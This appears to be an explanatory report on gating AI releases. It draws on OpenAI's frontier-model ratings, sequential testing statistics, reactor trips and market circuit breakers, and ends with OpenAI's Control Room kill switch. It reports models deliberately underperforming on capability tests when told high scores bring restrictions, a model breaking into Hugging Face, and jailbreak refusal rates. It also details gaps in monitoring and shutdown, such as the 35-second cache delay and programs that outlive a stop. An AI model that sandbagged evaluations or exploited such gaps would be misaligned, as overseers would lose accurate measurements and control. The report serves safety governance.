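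OpenAI uses two steps to decide which level a model has reached. It first runs automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that indicates a level may have been reached. The Safety Advisory Group then weighs these results with everything else it knows, and can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies. Reaching one of these scores therefore only starts a review, and the decision that triggers safeguards or a halt is a judgement.

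Astra's rating followed this pattern. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra far outperformed the previous model, GPT‑5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. The evidence is impressive, but OpenAI has published no cutoff score that would have decided the rating.

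Early criticism of the framework focused on this imprecision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, calls the High level for hacking vague and points out that AI could help human hackers enormously before it automated anything. It also calls the Critical level extremely high and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. Astra reached the Critical level less than 17 months after OpenAI published it, so that level was not as remote as it seemed. The complaint about assurance still holds, and OpenAI has not stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. If such a harm cost $200 billion and a delay cost $1 billion, the formula would put the limit at about 0.5%.

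OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the August revision of the framework, promises an approach that goes beyond the existing text and covers safeguards across training and deployment. No new version appears to have been published by the end of November. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, is a separate document about legal duties and leaves the older framework in place. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the highest level. Astra was the first model to reach that level, and OpenAI rated it against the 2025 definition because the update was not ready.

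### Warning levels below the limit

Karnofsky's buffer allowed for imperfect tests, but safeguards also take time to build, so some developers set a warning level below the limit. How far below depends on how fast capabilities rise, how often the developer tests and how long the safeguards take:

margin = growth per month × (months between tests + months to build safeguards)

Suppose Fernhill's limit is a score of 60 on some test, scores rise by 3 points a month, tests are three months apart, and safeguards take four months to build. The margin must cover the three months between tests plus the four months of building, so it is 3 × 7 = 21 points, and the warning level is 39. A model that scores just under 39 could reach 48 by the next test, which leaves four months before it reaches 60. The margin must also allow for error in the test and for the possibility that progress suddenly speeds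 up.

Google DeepMind calls its warning levels of this kind alert thresholds. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for its first level of hacking risk, at which a model significantly helps with high-impact cyberattacks. The model had not reached that level, but Google DeepMind thought a revised version might within the next few months. It sped up its work on safeguards and still released the model. This was consistent with the purpose of an alert, which requires a company to prepare but does not block a release.

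OpenAI has no separate alert threshold between High and Critical, but it starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a level. It also takes extra care with models it forecasts will reach Critical. It took this extra care with Astra for more than three weeks in August 2026, when it could not rule out Critical but had not yet confirmed it. The High level can also serve as a warning. OpenAI released its first model rated High for hacking in February 2026, so anyone who had taken that as the signal to prepare for Critical would have had about six months to do so.

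A margin protects against a developer's underestimates only if the safeguards below the limit are running. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for training and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which helps explain why a company might prefer a high warning level.

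### How clear the published limits are

The review by Stelling and colleagues, first published in December 2025, examines how precisely twelve developers have written their limits. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each developer's framework on each criterion from 0% to 100%. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher first scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

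Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without inventing anything new. The scores measure whether a company has written down commitments, not whether those commitments are good or the company follows them. A company could earn a high mark for a precise threshold that was far too lenient. The review discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

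METR had found that most of the frameworks contain conditions for halting, but Stelling and colleagues gave low scores when they assessed whether each company had clearly committed to stop development if its safeguards fell short. Four companies scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI earned its 50% for promising to halt at the Critical level but lost marks because it had not addressed withdrawing a model already in use. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework was firmer about pausing training than about stopping deployment. Meta would stop only if a model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, which lets through a model that only makes one easier. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

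xAI also illustrates how a clear limit can disappear. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework it published in August left them out. The change may have had another cause.

The review also looks for paired limits. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the level of risk, such as how many novices succeed with the unprotected model. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as how often attackers get past the filters. If the risk indicator exceeds its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own, and if it can't, the company pauses. This makes the response in an if-then commitment as testable as the condition that triggers it.

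Fernhill's figures show how a risk limit can determine both halves of a pair. Twelve novices in 100 succeed without the model, and Fernhill tolerates 20. Suppose 40 would succeed with the unfiltered model, and that anyone the filters stop does as well as someone without it. If a share s of users gets past the filters, the success rate is

12% + s × (40% − 12%)

This stays at or below 20% only if s is at most about 29%. If a later model raises the unfiltered rate to 60%, the limit on s falls to about 17%, so the filters must improve as the model does. Fernhill also has to measure s per person rather than per attempt, because filters that fail on 1% of attempts would let through about 40% of people who each tried 50 independent phrasings.

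None of the twelve developers scored above 10% for quantifying how well their safeguards against misuse must work. Stelling and colleagues suggest a limit such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and refusal is only one of several layers of protection. But OpenAI did not publish the refusal rate Astra had to reach, so outsiders cannot tell whether 91.5% was a pass.

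## Repeated tests against one threshold

Fernhill's model failed its first test with a ratio of 2 and passed the second with 1.25, after five weeks of work on the filters. The filters may have made the difference, but Fernhill could also have been lucky. Suppose it had changed nothing, and the model still doubled the novices' success rate from 12% to 24%. A new trial with 100 people in each group would give a ratio of 1.5 or less about 19% of the time, because so few people succeed.

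A one-in-five chance of a mistaken pass may be tolerable if the company runs the test once. But suppose it may try again after each failure. If a model that should fail passes each attempt with probability q, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.2, a model that the gate should stop has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once in five attempts, and an 89% chance in ten, even though the threshold stays at 1.5.

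Five trials provide plenty of evidence if the company uses all of it. If Fernhill always ran all five trials and calculated one ratio from the 500 novices in each group, a model that doubled the success rate would pass only about 2% of the time. Keeping only the best trial raises that to 67%.

Repeated tests can also cause the opposite mistake. A company that tests a harmless model every week and halts it at the first bad result will eventually get a bad result by chance. Whether testing ends at the first pass or the first fail, each extra test makes that result more likely to occur by chance.

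### Planned looks in clinical trials

Medical researchers have a good reason to look at results early, because patients may be receiving the worse treatment. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results while still running. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

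A trial usually counts a difference as significant if equally good treatments would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If researchers run this test at five evenly spaced points during the trial, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14.2%, according to SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, lecture slides on trial statistics. For five independent tests, such as retests with new participants, it would be 22.6%. The trial's figure is lower because each test includes the data from earlier ones. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks continuously, with no limit on the data, is certain to find a "significant" result eventually.

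Trial statisticians deal with this by planning the looks in advance and demanding stronger evidence at each one. They measure the evidence by z, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (roughly, the amount by which chance usually moves it). A trial with one analysis needs a z of 1.96. These are the boundaries for five evenly spaced looks with the same overall error rate:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
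|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 4.562 |
| 2 | 2.413 | 3.226 |
| 3 | 2.413 | 2.634 |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.281 |
| 5 | 2.413 | 2.040 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. O'Brien and Fleming divide 4.562 by the square root of the look number, which makes it very hard to stop the trial after the first few patients but leaves the final test almost as easy to pass as it would be without the earlier looks. According to SISCER, Pocock himself recommends against his boundary, whose high final value means a trial needs more patients.

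In his paper, Pocock applies his boundary to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth analysis, the difference between them had a p-value below 0.05, which would have been significant in a trial with a single analysis. His boundary required a p-value below 0.0158, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive.

Trials do stop early when the evidence is strong. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots after a stroke. It stopped at its first planned look, with results from 174 of the 690 intended patients, because its p-value of 0.004 was below that look's boundary of 0.0125. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports simulations of software experiments in which one interim look with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary raised the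 maximum sample size only slightly, by less than 4%.

Fernhill could copy this by recruiting its novices in five batches. It would open the gate early only if the measured ratio was below 1.5 by at least the number of standard errors in the table.

In medicine, a data and safety monitoring board usually reviews the interim results. SISCER describes a committee of three to nine outside experts that typically meets once or twice a year. The board advises the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, which makes the final decision but almost always accepts the advice. Pocock wanted some secrecy about interim results because doctors who see them may behave differently for the rest of the trial. An AI company has a similar reason to withhold a running score from its engineers, who could otherwise adjust the model until the score improved.

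Ciolino and colleagues think boards should generally treat the boundaries as guides rather than binding rules, because a board must also consider other factors, such as side effects. For an AI release, this would be a soft gate. A developer could keep the useful part of that discretion by letting its board halt a release before the boundary but not clear one that has failed to reach it.

### What to fix before the first attempt

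Fernhill can allow retests and still keep the overall chance of a mistaken pass at 20% if it makes each attempt harder to pass. With two attempts allowed, a model that should fail must have no more than a 10.6% chance of passing each one. With five, the limit is 4.4%. A model that doubles the success rate would score 1.25 or less about 7% of the time, so Fernhill's second result passes under a two-attempt rule but not under a five-attempt rule. The company therefore has to choose the number of attempts before it runs the first test.

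It also has to specify which changes to the model permit a retest. Small variants are easy to make, and five versions with trivially different filters would bring back the 67%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to do well on ordinary benchmarks, and warns that safety testing could raise similar concerns. Every variant a company submits should count towards its limit. If the model is unchanged, the company should add new data to the old under planned boundaries rather than start again.

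A system that has passed may also need a retest if it is later changed. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a company can rely on old logs when it alters an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. The paper explains that the logs stop being representative if someone makes an undeclared change to a tool, to the software that runs the model, or to the model itself while keeping its name.

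Each retest needs new questions or tasks. Engineers who know which questions a model failed can fix those answers without removing the ability behind them. Fernhill's laboratory recruited different novices for the second trial, but if it gave them the same task, the model may have passed only because its filters were tuned to that task.

Finally, the company should register each attempt before it starts and publish the result whether or not the model passes. An outsider who sees only a pass can't tell a first attempt from a fifth. In medicine, the reporting guideline in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* similarly asks researchers to explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines. Of 68 trials with planned interim analyses, however, *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* found that 24 did not disclose their stopping rules or boundaries.

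### Wald's test for a staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group of users first and widens access if little goes wrong. Staff will check the incident count from day to day. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes withdrawing a new model when its measured performance falls short by a set margin, but acknowledges that repeated checks make false withdrawals more common. It names a sequential test as the better-calibrated alternative.

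The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known test of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test, which factories used for quality control in the Second World War. The user chooses two rates and keeps a running score of which one fits the data better. Suppose Fernhill accepts 1 incident in 10,000 sessions and wants to halt at 2 in 10,000. An incident is twice as likely at the second rate, so each one adds

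ln(0.0002 / 0.0001) = 0.693

A clean session is very slightly less likely at the second rate, so each one changes the score by

ln(0.9998 / 0.9999) ≈ −0.0001

Fernhill also chooses two error rates. It accepts a 5% chance of halting a release whose true rate is 1 in 10,000, and a 5% chance of clearing one whose true rate is 2 in 10,000. Under Wald's formula, the limits are ±ln(0.95 / 0.05), or ±2.94. The score starts at zero. The release halts if the score reaches +2.94, and Fernhill clears it for more users if the score falls to −2.94.

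With no incidents, clearance takes about 29,400 sessions. Each incident adds roughly 6,900 clean sessions to the wait. Four incidents are not enough to halt the release, since together they add only 2.77. A fifth will halt it if it occurs within about the first 5,200 sessions.

A release that exactly meets the acceptable rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 29,400 sessions without an incident, so clearance normally takes longer. By Wald's approximations, the test needs about 86,000 sessions on average at the acceptable rate and 69,000 at the halt rate. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need nearly 160,000. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies Wald's method to AI agents, cites the proof that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at either the acceptable rate or the halt rate.

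The test can take a long time when the true rate is between those two. At about 1.44 incidents in 10,000, the score has no tendency to rise or fall, and the test takes about 125,000 sessions on average, with no upper limit. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this as a possible reason why medical trials have seldom used the method. Fernhill can set a maximum number of sessions, but it must also decide beforehand what happens when a test reaches it. If the gate is to stay hard, a release that reaches the maximum without clearance gets no new users.

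A long clean run can also delay a halt. After 20,000 clean sessions the score stands at −2. If an update then makes the model dangerous, it will take at least eight incidents to halt the release instead of five. Hospitals that monitor deaths have had the same problem. *Severe head injury in children*, which looked for a doubling in the odds of death in intensive care, reset the score to zero whenever it would have gone negative. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, describes the same method as a way to catch a decline quickly even after a series of good results. Resetting the score causes more false alarms, because the score never gets far from the halting limit. Fernhill could reasonably use Wald's test to clear each stage and the version with resets once the model is in general use.

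### Rare, hidden and linked incidents

At the halt rate, Fernhill would see about 14 incidents on average before its test stopped the release. This is acceptable if an incident is a deleted file that the user can restore, but not if it is a death. Lower rates also require far more data, as they do for the upper bound from clean trials. To distinguish 1 in 10 million from 2 in 10 million, the test would need at least 29.4 million clean sessions.

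Testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them. Zhou and colleagues developed tests in which an auditor chooses each new case based on earlier results and may stop at any time. Sometimes 20 cases are enough to reach a conclusion. A failure found this way shows that the system has a weakness, but a pass means little unless the auditor's search was good enough to find a failure if there was one.

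Some failures will be of a kind nobody has thought of. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next test session produces a new type of failure. A developer can check the bound after every session and stop testing when it falls below a limit, without invalidating the guarantee. The basic method assumes that test sessions are independent and resemble real use, and that somebody labels every failure correctly. Li and colleagues extend it to handle known differences between test tasks and real ones, and to use cheap automated labels backed by some accurate ones. The bound covers only the likelihood of a new type of failure, not its severity, so a catastrophic failure could still occur when the bound is low.

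Wald's calculation also assumes that sessions are independent. Suppose incidents come in batches of five, because one user finds a way past the filters and four others copy it. At the halt rate of 2 in 10,000, a batch arrives every 25,000 sessions on average. The release then has a 31% chance of reaching 29,400 clean sessions and being cleared, although Fernhill intended a 5% chance of clearing such a model by any route. A single early batch could also halt an acceptable release. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) offers a rule that controls needless halts without assuming independence, as long as the chance of an incident never exceeds the reference rate in any session, whatever happened in earlier sessions. The rule doesn't make a clean run better evidence of safety.

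Unreported incidents are even harder to correct for. If users report only one incident in four, a model with a true rate of 4 in 10,000 will appear to meet Fernhill's acceptable rate, and the test will probably clear it. A model may also underperform on capability tests before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on these tests when researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. Repeating a test can average out luck, but if a model underperforms in all five trials, pooling the results will only make the company more confident in a falsely reassuring score.

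## Automatic shutdown in reactors, process plants and markets

Fernhill can spend weeks testing a model before deciding whether to release it, but a nuclear reactor can go wrong in seconds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires reactors to have a system that shuts them down automatically. Engineers call such a shutdown a trip or a scram. Chemical plants and stock exchanges also have automatic shutdowns, and all three industries have used them long enough to learn how they fail.

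### How a reactor trips

The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual, explains the design in reactors built by the American manufacturer Combustion Engineering. A trip happens in five steps:

1. Four separate channels monitor the reactor, each with its own sensors for pressure, coolant flow and so on. None of these sensors feeds the ordinary controls, so a fault in the controls can't disable the protection.
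2. Each channel compares its readings with setpoints, the values at which it signals for a trip.
3. If two of the four channels signal for the same quantity, relays switch off and circuit breakers open. High pressure in one channel and low flow in another are not enough.
4. The open breakers cut power to the magnetic drives that hold up the control rods. The rods, which absorb neutrons, drop into the core and stop the chain reaction.
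5. The breakers stay open until staff reset them.

The system is fail-closed because it needs electricity to keep the reactor running rather than to stop it. A complete loss of power drops the rods. Losing one of the four power supplies opens only half the breakers, and the reactor keeps running.

The setpoint has to be well short of the point where damage begins. In these reactors, an alarm sounds when the cooling water pressure reaches 2,350 pounds per square inch, and the reactor trips at 2,400. The manual's accident analysis considers damage above 3,200, and above 3,500 the lid of the reactor vessel could lift and fail to close again. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* requires companies to choose settings at which the automatic action corrects the problem before the reading passes a safety limit.

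This margin must cover sensor error and the time the rods take to work. Suppose pressure could rise by 40 pounds per square inch (psi) each second, the rods took three seconds to stop the rise, and the sensors could read 30 psi too low. The setpoint would then have to be at least 40 × 3 + 30 = 150 psi below the limit. Fernhill's warning level followed the same reasoning, with time measured in months rather than seconds.

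One of the setpoints, the one for excess power, changes during operation. It starts at 30% of full power, and as operators raise the power they must press a button for each increase of 10 percentage points in the setpoint, up to a maximum of 106.5%. When power falls, the setpoint follows it down automatically, so a person has to act to loosen the limit but not to tighten it.

A trip also latches, so it stays in effect even if the reading returns to normal. *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, guidance from the NRC's predecessor, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, applies this to shutdowns that operators start by hand, which should run to completion once begun. If a reading has passed a safety limit, the company must investigate and then wait for the NRC to authorise a restart. After other unplanned trips, the company can decide for itself whether to restart, but it needs a procedure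 for establishing the cause first.

### Voting between channels

Suppose each channel has a probability p = 0.01 of failing to signal when it should, and that the channels fail independently. A system that trips when two out of three channels signal will miss a real emergency if two or three of them fail:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003

A single channel would miss 1 emergency in 100, so the voting system is more than 30 times as reliable.

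The same arithmetic applies to false trips. If each channel has a 0.01 chance of signalling in a given month when nothing is wrong, the chance that at least two of the three do so in the same month is again about 0.0003. This slightly overstates the risk of a false trip, because staff would usually repair the first channel before a second one failed. False trips cost money, and staff who experience many of them may start to distrust the alarm or look for ways to disable it.

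Other voting rules trade one kind of error against the other:

| Signals needed for a trip | Misses a real emergency | Trips for no reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 1 from each of two pairs | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says in its explainer *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* that the arrangement with two pairs is common for some reactor sensors.

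Combustion Engineering's fourth channel also makes maintenance easier. Staff can switch one channel off to test it, and the other three work as a two-out-of-three system. With only three channels, they would have to put the one under test into its tripped state, and a single false signal from either of the others would then shut down the reactor. Plants make only one key available for each type of trip to stop anyone from switching off two channels at once.

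### Shared causes of failure

The table understates the chance of a missed trip, because channels often fail for the same reason. Suppose 5% of each channel's failures come from something that disables all the channels together, such as a calibration mistake that a technician repeats on each one. This adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the chance of a missed trip, whatever the voting rule. The chance rises to about 0.0008 for the two-out-of-three system and about 0.0005 for the two-out-of-four system. The two-out-of-four figure is over a hundred times the one in the table.

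Records from real plants show the same pattern. The NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* (1998) used data from 1984 to 1998 to estimate that the automatic system would fail about 7 times in a million demands, with shared causes accounting for about 99% of that. The NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* estimated 22 failures in a million demands for another manufacturer's reactors, about 95% of them from shared causes. Nearly half of the estimated risk came from two identical circuit cards. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant, but staff found the fault before the reactor returned to power.

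A more serious case occurred at the Salem plant in New Jersey on 25 February 1983. The reactor had two breakers, either of which could stop it by opening. During startup, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system correctly signalled for a trip, but neither breaker opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, according to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983).

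The breakers were supposed to be fail-closed. Cutting the power to a small device on each one should have released a lever and opened the breaker, but the devices stuck, and a loss of power can't free a jammed part. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the sticking to excessive wear from improper maintenance. In 1974, after a similar fault at another plant, Westinghouse, which made the breakers, had recommended regular cleaning and light lubrication. The operator's button worked because it also sent current to a second device that forced the breakers open.

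The same failure had happened three days earlier. An operator had tripped the reactor at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so nobody noticed that the breakers had not responded to the signal, and the company restarted the plant. A proper review of the first trip would have found the fault before the second, which is why the restart procedure matters so much. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine at the time, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

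More breakers of the same kind would have done little to prevent the failure at Salem. The NRC instead required plants of this kind to connect the automatic signal to the second device as well. It later required an additional shutdown system, independent of the first from the sensors' output onwards. Combustion Engineering's version acts at 2,450 pounds per square inch, just above the normal trip, and cuts the power at a different place. Operators are also a useful backup. Allowing for a manual trip cut the Westinghouse study's estimated chance of failure by about 75%, mainly because the manual signal bypasses the two circuit cards.

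### Safety instrumented systems and proof tests

Refineries and chemical plants follow two international standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industries. Both concern systems with sensors, a logic unit and a final device, usually a valve that shuts off a flow. The process industries call these safety instrumented systems.

Engineers keep the safety system separate from the system that controls the plant day to day, because a fault in the everyday controls may be the cause of the emergency. Under the safety standard IEC 61511, a company can't claim that its everyday controls reduce a risk by more than a factor of ten unless it builds them to that standard.

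The standards grade each safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed:

| Level | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A company works out the level it needs from the risk it will tolerate. Suppose a chemical reactor overheats about once in 10 years and would explode if nothing stopped it. If the company tolerates one explosion in 2,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in every 200 overheatings, a probability of 0.005, which falls within SIL 2.

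Meeting this figure depends heavily on testing. A valve that stays open for years can rust in place, and nobody will know until someone tries to close it. In a proof test, staff trigger the system deliberately and check that everything moves. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year and tests are T years apart. Just after a test, the probability of a hidden fault is close to zero. It then grows by about λ each year and reaches λT just before the next test, so the average is

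average probability of failure ≈ λ × T / 2

With one hidden fault per 100 years and a test every year, the average probability that the system fails when needed is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, which is the figure the company requires. If a manager saves money by testing every four years instead, the probability rises to 0.02. The equipment is unchanged, but the system now meets only SIL 1, and the company should expect an explosion about every 500 years.

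The formula assumes that each test finds every fault. If the test finds only 80% of them and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years, the average with yearly tests is 0.004 + 0.010 = 0.014, mostly from the faults the test misses.

Testing a safety system can also leave it disabled. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a British fuel depot, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The tank's gauge had stuck. The depot had followed the principle of separation by installing a separate switch that should have stopped the flow, but the switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. Nobody had fitted the padlock because nobody at the site knew what it was for, so the switch did not work.

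### Circuit breakers in stock markets

After the stock market crash of October 1987, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the three main American exchanges agreed to halt trading during large falls, as *Critical Market Crashes* recounts. The case for these circuit breakers is that a pause gives brokers time to reach their clients and clients time to find money and think.

The current American rule compares the S&P 500, an index of large companies, with its close on the previous day:

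| Fall in the index | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The first two levels don't apply after 3:25 in the afternoon. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the index reached the 7% level on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the 16th it fell that far almost as soon as the market opened, and it finished the day 12% down. It never reached the 13% level. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were reviewing their own rule, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without it.

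China's stock market circuit breaker worked much worse. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, and within minutes of reopening the loss reached 7%. The same happened on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

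The thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had good reason to do so immediately. The American rule leaves 6 points between its first two thresholds, and the second triggers only another short pause. But the breaker was not the only cause of the turmoil. The index rose by about 2% on the first day without it, then fell by about 5% on the next.

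### Whether a known threshold attracts trading

Prices can be pulled towards a circuit breaker because traders know where it is and can act before it closes the market. Steam pressure doesn't rise faster because a setpoint is near. Economists call the pull in markets the magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) traces it to traders' fear that they will be unable to sell once the price reaches the limit.

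Researchers have mostly studied this magnet effect with price limits, which stop a single share or contract from trading beyond a set price on a given day. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews earlier results and finds no consensus. A study of 345 Taiwanese stocks in 1998 and 1999 found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. Researchers also observed the effect in Korea. In US Treasury bond futures, however, Arak and Cook found that prices tended to turn back before the limit. The 2018 study of Chinese shares also reports that limits cooled trading rather than attracting it, although China's market-wide breaker had failed two years earlier.

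The Taiwanese result is weaker evidence against circuit breakers than it first appears, because breakers are meant to slow a panic, and the clear effect was on rising prices. *Critical Market Crashes* reports that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict breakers in 1987 and suffered some of the largest losses. This comparison covers few countries, and those with volatile markets may have been more likely to adopt strict rules.

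Simulations avoid that problem because researchers can run the same crash with and without a breaker. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which some traders sell automatically when prices fall past a certain point. Price limits and circuit breakers contained a fall about equally well when they used the same price range and time window. The result depends on the traders' programmed behavior, so it can't show how real people react to a threshold.

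The evidence suggests that a known threshold sometimes attracts trading, and that this risk is greatest when crossing the threshold has severe consequences and people have time to act first. Both conditions can apply to AI companies. For example, a developer that expects a stricter release rule in March has a reason to release its model in February.

### Rules for designing an automatic gate

These cases support several rules for anyone designing an automatic gate:

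- Keep its sensors and controls separate from the system it may have to stop.
- Set the threshold early enough to allow for measurement error and for the time that stopping takes.
- Make a loss of power or signal stop the system, and add a second way of stopping it that works differently.
- Let the limit tighten automatically, but require a person to loosen it.
- Test the whole chain on a schedule, including the final valve or breaker, and check afterwards that everything is switched back on.
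- Keep the system stopped until someone has found out why it stopped.
- If people can react to the threshold, leave plenty of room between a short pause and a full closure.

All three industries can follow these rules because they can measure the relevant variable directly and almost instantly. A process plant can measure the pressure that would burst a pipe, and an exchange records the price of every trade. No instrument measures how much a model raises the chance of an attack, so Fernhill's servers could enforce the laboratory's result but could not produce it themselves.

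A vote among several laboratories doesn't solve this either, because a model that underperforms on tests could give all of them misleading results, just as one maintenance fault disabled both of Salem's breakers. Automatic stops are better suited to things a computer can count, such as a model's attempts to connect to an outside network.

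## Stopping an AI system automatically

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced an automatic stop of this kind for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can end a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Like the breakers in a reactor, Control Room only carries out the stop after a person or a monitoring system decides that one is needed.

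### How Control Room stops a job

Engineers call the running of a trained model inference. At OpenAI, a research job such as a training experiment or a test sends requests to an inference engine, which consists of a model and the chips that run it. ETV Bharat describes how Control Room fits between them:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room and requests an identifier, which links the job to an approved safety case.
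2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier.
3. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to an inference engine with its request.
4. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may still run. If it may, the model generates a response and the engine sends it back.
5. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
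6. At the engine's next check, Control Room denies permission. The engine refuses the request, and the output ends.

One job may use several models at once. All its requests carry the same identifier, so a single order cuts the job off from every model, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains. OpenAI can also stop one job without disturbing the rest. Just after the Hugging Face break-in in July, it instead had to pause frontier models on every research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one.

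The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions. Checking with a central service before every request would be slow at OpenAI's volume of traffic, so an engine can reuse a permission for a short time, even if someone has stopped the job since. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. That could put a heavy load on the central service, because a permission that lasts one second needs renewing 35 times as often as one that lasts 35 seconds.

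AI agents can do a lot in 35 seconds, and people take much longer than that to read an alert. If a job runs 1,000 agents and each writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, they produce 1.75 million tokens before the output ends.

### What the check covers

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided against asking researchers to build a stop function into each job, because research jobs are decentralised and change often. A researcher in a hurry could easily break the function while rewriting something else. All the jobs have to go through the inference engines, which use a few uniform code paths, so one check there covers every job and works even if the job's own code is faulty.

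The job's code keeps running after a stop, although it can't get any more output from a model. If a model has already started a program that copies files, that program could continue. Somebody would have to shut it down separately, and until then OpenAI would depend on the sandbox to contain it.

Control Room is fail-closed. If a fault or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it works again, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to frontier research at the time of the announcement and would extend to other research within days.

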